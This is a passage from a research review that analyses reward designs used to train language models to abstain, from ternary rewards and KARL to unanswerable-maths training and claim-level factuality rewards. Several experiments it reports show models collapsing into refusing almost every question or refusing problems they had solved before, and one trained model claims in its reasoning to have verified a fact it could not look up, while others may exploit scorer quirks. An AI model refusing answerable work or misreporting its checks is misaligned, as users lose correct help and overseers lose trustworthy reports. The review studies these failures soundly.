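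Even so, both models were wrong on about two in five of the questions they answered. On MuSiQue, Llama answered 24.2% of the questions and got only a third of those right. Under the threshold rule, it should have answered only when it had at least an even chance of being right, so its confidence seems poorly calibrated on questions that require combining several facts.

The fall in hallucination from 43.5% to 19.4% in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, in which Llama answered CRAG questions with up to 50 web pages in the prompt, so some errors may be misreadings of a page. With retrieved documents, the ternary reward also raised Llama's average accuracy over the four sets, from 37.7% to 44.4%. Models that hallucinated less to begin with improved less. On CRAG with retrieval, errors fell from 45.1% to 21.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 27.1% to 18.2%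 for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

Part of the advantage over older methods comes from training on fresh answers. Wei and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed collection of better and worse replies. In the tests with retrieval, Llama trained this way was wrong on 51.1% of questions, against 18.8% for GRPO with the ternary reward. Rebuilding the collection after each round of training cut errors to 31.7% by the third round, but they rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

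### Collapse into abstention

The same reward can produce a model that answers almost nothing. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based program, Llama got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong and practically none right, and abstained on the rest. They attribute this to the program's coarser signal. The threshold rule suggests a more specific mechanism. If the program rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, the model's chance of success looks smaller than it is, and abstaining yields more reward even on questions the model can answer.

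In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training can also collapse with a judge model. They trained the same two models on 19,200 questions from NQ. Under the fixed ternary reward, abstentions rose steeply in the first steps while correct answers declined. With 64 questions per update, Llama soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped.

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the groups of answers that GRPO compares. They sampled eight replies per question from the untrained models and found that most groups mixing abstentions with other replies contained only abstentions and wrong answers. The ternary reward always favours abstaining in such groups, so early training pushes the model strongly towards abstaining before it has learned to answer better.

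It isn't clear why TruthRL avoided this, and neither paper isolates the cause. Wei and colleagues also used 64 questions per update, the same learning rate and the same KL coefficient of 0.001. But their models reasoned before answering, while Gao and colleagues' models answered directly, and the two teams trained on different questions.

Search agents, which query a search engine several times before answering, are a more extreme case. Their errors can come from a failed search as well as from memory. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed amount for abstaining. With an abstention reward of 0.05, the agent ended up refusing 99.9% of questions, although that reward should make abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of success is below 5%. The same agent trained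 without an abstention reward answered 49.3% correctly. GRPO probably contributed to the refusals, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so removes their scale. Refusing is also much easier to learn than searching well.

KARL addresses this by changing the reward according to the group of replies. If at least one of the eight replies is correct, KARL treats the question as within the model's knowledge. Correct answers then earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If no reply is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. Wei and colleagues had tried a similar approach, rewarding abstention on a fixed list of questions that the model had failed 256 times before training. This slightly lowered the average score, which they attributed to the list not reflecting what the model learned during training. KARL instead repeats the check at every step.

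It is possible to work out how cautious this reward makes a model. Suppose the model has a chance *p* of answering correctly, and *m* of the other replies in the group attempt an answer. An attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average. An abstention earns +1 only if all *m* attempts fail, so its average is 2(1 − *p*)^*m* − 1. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, abstaining pays when

$$(1-p)^m > p$$

If all seven other replies are attempts, the threshold is about 0.2, compared with 0.5 under the fixed ternary reward. It rises to about 0.32 with three attempts and 0.5 with one. The reward therefore favours answering while most of the group is still trying, but this effect weakens as more replies abstain.

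This may be why Gao and colleagues needed a second technique. When they used the moving reward alone, Llama's accuracy on NQ fell from 38.7% before training to 36.0%. The full method therefore uses an accuracy-only reward, which scores an abstention no higher than a wrong answer, for half of the questions in the first stage of training. The moving reward covers all questions only in the second stage. When the first stage used the accuracy-only reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never resumed.

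| Training, tested on NQ | Llama correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Accuracy-only | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL gives more correct answers than the untrained models and far fewer wrong ones. Whether it improves on the fixed reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per hundred questions, Llama trained with KARL gives 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones than Llama trained with the fixed reward. About 60% of the 13 extra answers are therefore correct, which makes KARL better for Llama if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. For Qwen, only 43% of the extra answers are correct, so by the same standard the fixed reward is better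 on these questions, even though Qwen trained with it doesn't answer 83% of them.

Gao and colleagues reach a different verdict, that KARL scores highest on every dataset with both models, because they use a reliability score taken from Xu and colleagues. With *T*, *U* and *F* for the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, it is

$$(1-U)(1-F) + UT = T + U(1-U)$$

The simpler form on the right shows that replacing wrong answers with abstentions raises the score until the model abstains on half of the questions, and lowers it after that. Qwen trained with the fixed reward abstains on well over half, so it scores 26.0, compared with 51.3 when trained with KARL. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, however, Qwen scores higher on the same measure with the fixed reward (91.1) than with KARL (89.4).

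KARL's results also depend on the training questions. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. The training set had too few questions beyond the model's knowledge for it to learn to decline them.

### How large the reward for abstaining should be

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. It kept the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. The thresholds in the table are calculated from these rewards.

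| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row matches the threshold rule. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining when the reward for it is −0.5. But the same reward can affect the two models very differently. At 0, Qwen abstains on 16% of questions and Granite on 78%. Before training, with the option to abstain, Qwen answered 65.4% correctly and Granite 44.8%, so many more of Granite's questions probably fell below the threshold. A reward that suits one model can therefore make another abstain on most questions. The test set had only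 about 100 questions, so the margin of error is near ten points, but the difference in abstention between the two models is far larger.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, and it never learned to abstain through reinforcement learning alone. Jha and colleagues therefore added a round of supervised training first, in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model abstained on 39% of problems and made about half as many errors as the untrained model. It got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, while the model trained with reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong. Adding the supervised step thus reduced errors by 8 percentage points but correct answers by 31.

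Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed reward on agents that had first been trained on 5,000 examples of successful searching, and these agents did not collapse. As the abstention reward rose from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, refusals rose from 23.9% to 33.8% to 42.1%, and the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 64.9% to 70.8% to 75.0%. Raising the reward to 0.8 brought no further gain. At that level, the agent should have answered only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right, but 74.7% of its answers were right. Beyond some point, the model can't judge its own chances accurately enough to meet the threshold a stricter reward sets.

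Their proposed alternative sets a separate abstention reward for each question. Before training for abstention, they measure how often an ordinary agent answers the question correctly. If that rate is *p*, abstaining earns 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor that the researchers set between 0 and 1. At their preferred value of 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.21 on a question with a 30% success rate and about 0.45 on one with a 5% success rate. Answering and abstaining earn the same reward on average when the success rate is roughly 25%. A correction also lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses less often.

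The changing reward prevented the collapse in agents that had not studied search examples. They refused 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. Agents with prior training improved modestly over a fixed reward. At similar refusal rates, their accuracy was 50.9% with the changing reward (γ of 0.25, 22.5% refusals) and 48.8% with a fixed reward of 0.2 (23.9% refusals). Accuracy still fell as refusals rose, although Zhang and colleagues say that their method breaks the trade-off between accuracy and caution.

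### Training the model or filtering its answers

Another option is to use the model without further training and decide after it answers whether to show the answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Their prompts state a confidence threshold, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended. For a threshold *t*, a correct answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong answer scores −*t*, and an abstention scores 0.

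Four versions of reinforcement learning differed in how they grouped the replies and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold. The alternative to reinforcement learning used a selector, a separate copy of the model that was trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions to predict whether an answer was right. At test time, the original model produced one answer, and the system released it if the selector's estimate exceeded the threshold.

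On TriviaQA, averaged over two thresholds absent from training, the results were as follows.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Filter using the untrained model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious, but the selector answered more questions with fewer errors. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions the selector answered fell from about 41% to 21%. The model trained with a reward that followed the threshold reduced its answers by only 2 percentage points, about the same as a version whose reward ignored it. This gives little support to the idea that one trained model could adjust its caution to each user's request. One likely obstacle,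 according to Terven and colleagues, is that when every sampled reply to a question is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards equally, and the comparison within the group cancels the shift.

Each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions, and results varied so much between runs that none of the differences among the four versions was reliable. Terven and colleagues also graded by exact match during training, the same kind of grading that preceded TruthRL's collapse. When they reviewed a sample of replies, they judged 40 of the 62 that the program had marked wrong to be correct, though they had not drawn the sample to estimate the overall error rate. They don't conclude that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention. On NQ, the selector scored below a system that always abstains, as did every other method they tried.

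### Two methods called restrictive

KnowRL and BARREL are two of the three methods that Wang and colleagues criticised for relying on short outputs or refusals. Both train reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before a short final answer.

In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) observed that reasoning models use more tokens when they get a fact wrong than when they get it right, and attributed this to two patterns. In "last-minute guessing", the model reasons at length without reaching a conclusion, then commits to an answer anyway. In "second-thought spiralling", it finds the right answer but abandons it after further reasoning. To correct these patterns, the researchers first trained models to imitate chains of thought written by GPT-4, which consider several candidate answers and then either confirm the well-supported one or admit ignorance. They then applied GRPO with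 rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, answering scores better on average than refusing whenever the chance of being correct exceeds 25%, so the reward itself encourages fairly bold answering. It grades only the final answer or refusal, not the claims in the reasoning.

Yang and colleagues report that BARREL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's reliability from 39.33% to 61.48%, on the same score that KARL uses. The starting model had already been trained on another model's reasoning. Plain GRPO is the more informative baseline. It answered 47.2% of questions correctly and almost never abstained, while BARREL answered 40.7% correctly. The formula for the reliability score implies that BARREL abstained on roughly 30% of questions and got about 30% wrong. Per hundred questions, it therefore gave 6 or 7 fewer correct answers than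 plain GRPO and more than 20 fewer wrong ones.

The label fits KnowRL's reward less well, because the reward also checks the facts in the reasoning. This check can matter as much as the final answer, since a refusal after fully supported reasoning earns the same total as a correct answer after reasoning with no supported facts.

KnowRL's results, however, look like those of refusal training. Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 300 SimpleQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Correct answers stayed at 5 out of 300, so the whole improvement came from refusing. Because the model could answer so few questions correctly, KnowRL's rewards should have trained it to refuse nearly all of them, but it still answered about three in five.

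The results also provide little evidence that checking the reasoning helped. Ren and colleagues tried TruthRL's simpler reward on the same two models. The DeepSeek model gave 61.0% wrong answers, slightly more than with KnowRL, while Skywork gave 56.0%, slightly fewer than its 60.3% with KnowRL. With 300 questions, differences this small could easily be chance. The tests score only final answers, so they do not show whether the claims in the reasoning became more accurate, the result most relevant to long answers.

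### One decision per answer

Short questions are well suited to studying when a model should answer. Every reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, so readers can see how many correct answers a model gave up to avoid errors. In the better experiments, the reduction in errors clearly outweighed the loss of correct answers, and the errors avoided included extrinsic ones. In its broad form, Wang and colleagues' claim that such methods leave extrinsic hallucination unaddressed is therefore wrong for short answers.

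But these experiments gave the models no practice in choosing what to include. Gao and colleagues capped answers to factual questions at 64 tokens, and Terven and colleagues at 32. Both limits are too short for a biography. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a three-level reward is less suited to long answers, which need finer scoring.

TruthRL's grading instructions count a list as correct only if it contains exactly the same items as the reference answer. Suppose someone asks which four novels Jane Austen published in her lifetime, and the model names three correctly but adds *Persuasion*, which appeared after her death. The reply earns −1. Without *Persuasion*, the list is incomplete and should still earn −1. Answering "I don't know" raises the reward to 0, so the model can gain by withholding the three correct titles along with the wrong one, but not by removing only the wrong one.

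## Training experiments on questions that have no answer

A model can have two different reasons to reply "I don't know". The first is that the question can't be answered, as in "A bookseller sold copies of *Emma* at 21 shillings each. How much did he take?" The number of copies is missing, and a careful reader can see this without knowing anything about the book. The second is that the model doesn't know the answer, as might happen when someone asks how many copies of *Emma* were printed in the first edition. That question has an answer, but nothing in its wording shows whether a particular model has stored it.

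The two kinds of question also lead to different errors. A model that assumes 500 copies and works out the bookseller's takings has added something the prompt doesn't support, which is an intrinsic hallucination. Making up a print run for *Emma* is an extrinsic hallucination. Training on unanswerable questions can therefore reduce extrinsic hallucination only if the model also learns to decline questions that have answers it doesn't know.

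*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) sorts unanswerable questions by whether the necessary information is missing from the question, missing from a supplied text, or unknown to everyone. "Where are all aliens located?" is a well-formed question about the world, and a confident answer would be an extrinsic hallucination, but a model can learn to decline it without learning to recognize gaps in its own knowledge.

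### Removing the answer from a maths problem

The best-known training set of this kind comes from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, one of the three works that Wang and colleagues criticised. They took 40,307 competition problems and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make them unsolvable. It could delete a necessary condition, make one vague, add an unrealistic one, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself. They also instructed it to try solving its own version and to avoid telltale words such as "unspecified". If none of these changes suited a problem, it could decline to rewrite it.

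In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the erased number is 7. The rewritten version omits the starting number. The answer 7 still fits, but so does 37, if the list runs from 27 to 44. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model, when trained with unanswerable problems, noted that many lists fit and replied "I don't know".

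The Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) dataset contains problems that o3-mini rewrote to make them unanswerable. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged that 86.93% of the rewrites were unanswerable. By that estimate, about one in eight still has an answer, and training rewards the model for refusing to give it. The reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so that share is uncertain. The test set is cleaner and contains 246 problems that people verified.

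### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues trained four open models with PPO for 200 steps. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" in reply to an unanswerable one, and 0 for any other response.

When every training problem has an answer, refusing never earns a reward. Shi and colleagues found that models trained this way almost stopped refusing, and they call this loss the hallucination tax. According to their abstract, refusal rates can fall by more than 80% in relative terms. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the human-labelled UMWP set before training and 8% afterwards, a relative fall of 73%.

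Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones restored refusals in three of the four models. In the table, each arrow goes from the figure for ordinary reinforcement learning to the figure for the 10% mix. SelfAware is a set of factual questions that nobody can answer.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, % refused | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
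| SUM test, % refused | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| SelfAware, % refused | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Solvable maths, % correct (mean of five sets, computed) | 52.8 → 50.0 | 53.4 → 49.8 | 49.4 → 47.2 | 33.8 → 31.8 |

Accuracy on solvable problems fell by two to four points on average. The Qwen models had the largest losses, 7 to 10 points, on a set of only 40 competition questions. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training mix, but refused about 90% of the time when they made up 30%. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

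The reward itself accounts for some of this cost. Let *u* be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unanswerable, and *p* its chance of solving the problem if there is an answer. Answering earns (1 − *u*)*p* on average and refusing earns *u*, so refusing pays when

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If a model can't tell unanswerable problems from answerable ones, the share of unanswerable problems in training determines when it should refuse. When that share is 10%, the model should refuse any problem it would have less than an 11% chance of solving if the problem were answerable. At 30% the threshold rises to 43%, and at 50% the model should refuse everything. Most of this incentive to refuse disappears for models that can recognise unanswerable problems.

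The formula also shows that the reward does little to encourage a model to admit ignorance. Declining a hard problem benefits the model only if the problem might be flawed. If the model is certain that an answer exists, *u* is zero, and even a hopeless guess earns at least as much as a refusal.

### Rewarding an account of what is missing

A bare "I don't know" provides no evidence that the model found the flaw in the question. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) warns that supervised training directly on SUM's labels, which include no reasoning, would teach a model to give that reply every time. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to prevent empty refusals by also rewarding a correct explanation. One of their examples states that cos(arctan *x*) = *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*. A good reply declines to answer and explains that the problem never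 defines *y*.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. The questions came from *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of datasets for testing when models decline to answer. The second stage applied GRPO to SUM problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Declining an unanswerable problem earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if a small judge model found that the explanation matched a reference. On answerable problems, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1.

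Liang and colleagues tested the result on about 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine, fact-checking and other fields. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with correct reason | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Untrained, five examples in prompt | 59.2 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 23.2 |
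| Supervised stage only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 55.4 | 17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 53.3 | 12.5 |
| No unanswerable training questions | 4.4 | 3.1 | 67.5 | 0.5 |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 82.4 | 63.8 | 46.1 | 36.2 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 |

Refusing was much easier to learn than explaining. Reinforcement learning alone brought refusals close to the final level, but the model could seldom name the flaw in a question. Most of that ability came from the worked examples. Without the reward for explanations, the model gave a correct reason for 50.2% of the unanswerable questions, and the reward added about five points. The judge may have limited this gain. In a sample of 174 explanations on SUM, it rejected 94 that a stronger model, o4-mini, accepted.

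Liang and colleagues stress that accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But the version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to refuse reduced the gain by about ten points.

The penalty of −1 discourages admissions of ignorance even more than the reward Shi and colleagues used. Suppose the model has no chance of solving a problem but could explain perfectly what is wrong with it if it is flawed. Guessing earns 0, while refusing earns *u* − (1 − *u*), which is positive only if *u* exceeds one half. Such a model should therefore guess unless it thinks the problem is more likely flawed than sound.

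### The case for training on unanswerable questions

This kind of abstention is easy to check. The label comes from how the problem was constructed, and a program can look for "I don't know" in the final answer without a judge model or a source of facts. The label also stays valid as the model improves, whereas a list of facts the model doesn't know goes out of date during training.

Models also quickly learn to refuse. In the hallucination-tax experiments, the two models that had already been trained to follow instructions often reached their final refusal rates within 50 steps. Reinforcement learning for Abstain-R1 took 100 steps and about 20 GPU-hours. Both projects told the model in the prompt that it could reply "I don't know", so the refusals may depend on that instruction.

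Training works quickly partly because models often notice the flaw beforehand but answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found this in reasoning models tested on SUM. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured it by reading the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When information was missing, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model recognised this in 45.3% of cases but declined to answer in only 18.6%. Ordinary GRPO on questions with missing premises raised these figures to 64.7% and 52.7%, while accuracy on sound questions fell from 91.8% to 90.3%.

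Prompting the model to check for missing information before answering produced the same refusal rate, 52.7%, with 89.1% accuracy on sound questions. Gu and colleagues trained the model to write whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it decides the question is not. This raised the refusal rate to 88.5% but lowered accuracy on sound questions to 86.8%. They argue that the trade-off is worthwhile in medicine, where people often leave out symptoms or test results and still want a recommendation.

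### Recognising a flawed question without knowing one's limits

A model might learn to check whether a question supplies every quantity needed to answer it. It would then decline to calculate the bookseller's takings. But a question about the print run of *Emma* has no missing quantities, so the model would state a number whether or not it had reliably learned the correct one. It could score perfectly on unanswerable questions and still hallucinate about books as often as it did before training.

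Shi and colleagues believe their models learned more than this. They cite the rise in refusals on SelfAware, from 1% to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, as evidence that training on mathematics taught the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they used only the 1,032 SelfAware questions that nobody can answer, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. They report no results on SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, which could have shown whether the model refused those too.

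The wording of a question may also reveal whether it has an answer. Kamiński and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only which words occur could separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also trained classifiers on the internal activations of six models. Those trained on SelfAware performed at or barely above chance when identifying the flawed problems in SUM, which would suggest that models represent SelfAware's unanswerable questions and SUM's flawed problems differently. But after the researchers removed the wording cues, the classifiers transferred clearly better in three of the six models, and the researchers regard the matter as unresolved.

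Abstain-R1 provides the most direct measurement, though Liang and colleagues present it differently. They tested the model on multiple-choice factual questions and counted every refusal of an answerable question as a fault, but if the model doesn't know the answer, a user would want it to refuse. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from their figures.

| Answerable questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong (computed) |
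|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 77.6 → 77.4 | 8.6 → 12.0 | 13.8 → 10.6 |
| Carnatic music, an obscure subject | 20.1 → 20.4 | 35.4 → 38.9 | 44.5 → 40.7 |
| MMLU, textbook subjects | 56.7 → 57.7 | 4.6 → 2.6 | 38.7 → 39.7 |

On PopQA and Carnatic music, the model made three or four fewer errors per hundred questions and lost almost no correct answers, so some caution carried over, mostly to questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The effect is small compared with the 59-point rise in refusals of unanswerable questions, and it is absent on MMLU. On Carnatic music, the trained model was still wrong on two-thirds of the questions it attempted. The supervised stage had included questions about world knowledge, so the gain may not come from the maths problems.

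Pan and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction with TIAR, which adjusts the advantage of an abstention to the group's success rate. They trained a model on 656 factual questions that all have answers, many of them beyond the model's knowledge, and tested it on AbstentionBench, where many questions rest on false premises or lack context. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified.

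TIAR beat the fixed ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would give, and each result comes from a single run. The paper claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but in its main comparison TIAR ranks first without a tie in one category with a Llama model and in two with a Qwen model. The comparison also includes no untrained model, so it can't show whether training on unknown facts made either model better at spotting unanswerable questions.

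*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats recognizing an unsolvable problem and recognizing one beyond the model's capacity as separate skills. The model can give either label, and each has its own reward. Correctly calling a problem unsolvable earns 1, and wrongly doing so incurs a penalty of 0.5. The reward for saying a problem is beyond its capacity depends on how often the model's other attempts succeed. Training with both rewards raised Qwen3-4B's detection of unsolvable problems from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable ones from 43.4% to 69.4%. Most of the test problems were logic puzzles. On competition mathematics, detection reached only 40.4%.

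When Peng and colleagues left unsolvable problems out of the training data, their models did not learn to detect the contradictions in such problems, despite practice in admitting difficulty. Their experiments don't test whether practice with contradictions teaches models to admit difficulty, a question that matters more for extrinsic hallucination.

A reward meant to make a model abstain when it doesn't know the answer can also make it abstain when it does. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training with a penalty for wrong answers on school maths problems that all have answers. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, the model abstained even on problems it had always solved before training.

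Training a model to refuse questions that lead to one kind of factual error can also fail to make it refuse those that lead to another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a Llama model given supervised training to decline questions where its errors had little connection to anything it had stored about the subject. The model then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions where its errors drew on real associations with the subject. The false claim that *Emma* carried Austen's name on its title page is probably an error of the second kind, since it links a real book to its real author.

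## Training experiments on long answers

At least two groups were training models on long answers before Wang and colleagues described their research gap in December 2025. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first released *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026) in August 2025, with a reward built from individual claims. A separate team, Chen, Asai and colleagues, followed in October with Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), the all-or-nothing reward whose mathematics appears above.

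### The cost of checking every claim

Both teams used VeriScore, which checks each claim in an answer against web search results. The score is usually the share of claims that those results support.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed VeriScore on 50 answers in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. When the steps ran one after another, VeriScore took almost four minutes per answer, with about 33 searches and 336,000 tokens of model input. It took about 11 seconds when the steps ran in parallel.

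Training requires a score for every answer the model generates. Binary RAR typically trained for 2,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 256,000 answers. Scoring them all with VeriScore would take more than eight million searches. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewrote VeriScore to send its requests in batches, which cut the time per answer to less than five seconds, but scoring alone still used 32 high-end GPUs. The later methods differ from theirs in what they reward and in how they avoid this much searching and computation.

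### Accuracy, detail and relevance

If *F* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* the number of all claims, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set the reward at

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is nearly the share of true claims. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. A biography with five claims, all true, scores 5/6, or 0.83, while the Austen biography with 19 true claims out of 20 scores 19/21, or 0.90.

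The second term rewards detail, but because it is logarithmic, each additional true claim adds less than the one before. Without this term, adding a claim to the Austen biography raises the expected reward only if the claim has at least a 90% chance of being true. With the term included and λ set to 0.1, an 82% chance is enough.

The third term guards against answers that are accurate and detailed but beside the point. In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The first two terms reward this answer highly. To compute the third, the untrained model writes its own answer and then judges which of the two answers is better.

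The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions written by a larger Llama model, because filtering real chatbot conversations for factual questions had let through many poor ones. The team first trained the model to imitate the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 questions, with a chain of reasoning before each answer. The team then applied GRPO on another 4,000 questions, using a variant that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the differences in reward still affects training. With μ at 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds about as much reward as raising the share of true claims by ten percentage points.

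The experiments tested several versions on six sets of open-ended questions. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

| Terms in the reward | Supported, % of claims | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
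| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper presents the version rewarded for accuracy and relevance as its main model. It made about half as many unsupported claims as the untrained model and 23% more supported ones, so it did not become accurate by writing less. The abstract credits a reward that considers accuracy, detail and relevance together, but this version sets λ, the weight on the detail term, to zero, so the reported increase in detail came without that term.

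The relevance term matters more. The version with the highest share of supported claims, 74.5%, looks best in the first three columns but has the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with general facts that had little to do with the question.

The relevance term also accounts for about two thirds of the main model's advantage in win rate over direct preference optimisation, an older training method. That method reached almost the same accuracy (67.8%) but won only 37.8% of comparisons, while GRPO with the accuracy term alone won 43.5%. Training on fresh answers improved accuracy far more in TruthRL's short-answer experiments than it did here.

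On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the trained model's claims still lacked support.

The model's answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show what it learned to leave out. Before training, it named a British founder, put emergency department visits at 170,000 a year and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a staff psychiatrist. After training, it named no founder or staff and described the emergency department only as one of the busiest in the city. A reward for short answers gives a model no chance to practise dropping or softening some claims while still answering. The trained model's chain of reasoning is less reassuring, because it includes the hospital's address and a claim to have verified it before, although the model could not look anything up.

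The tests also use VeriScore, though with different language models inside it than during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may have adapted to quirks of the scorer, and that they did not have people check the results, which would cost an estimated $4 per answer.

### One verdict on the whole answer

In Binary RAR, a judge model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer for contradictions with eight passages from web pages, instead of splitting the answer into claims. This processes answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected the pages before training. They selected real chatbot conversations with checkable facts and searched Google with the text of the chatbot's existing reply. They kept up to ten pages for each prompt and dropped prompts with fewer than three.

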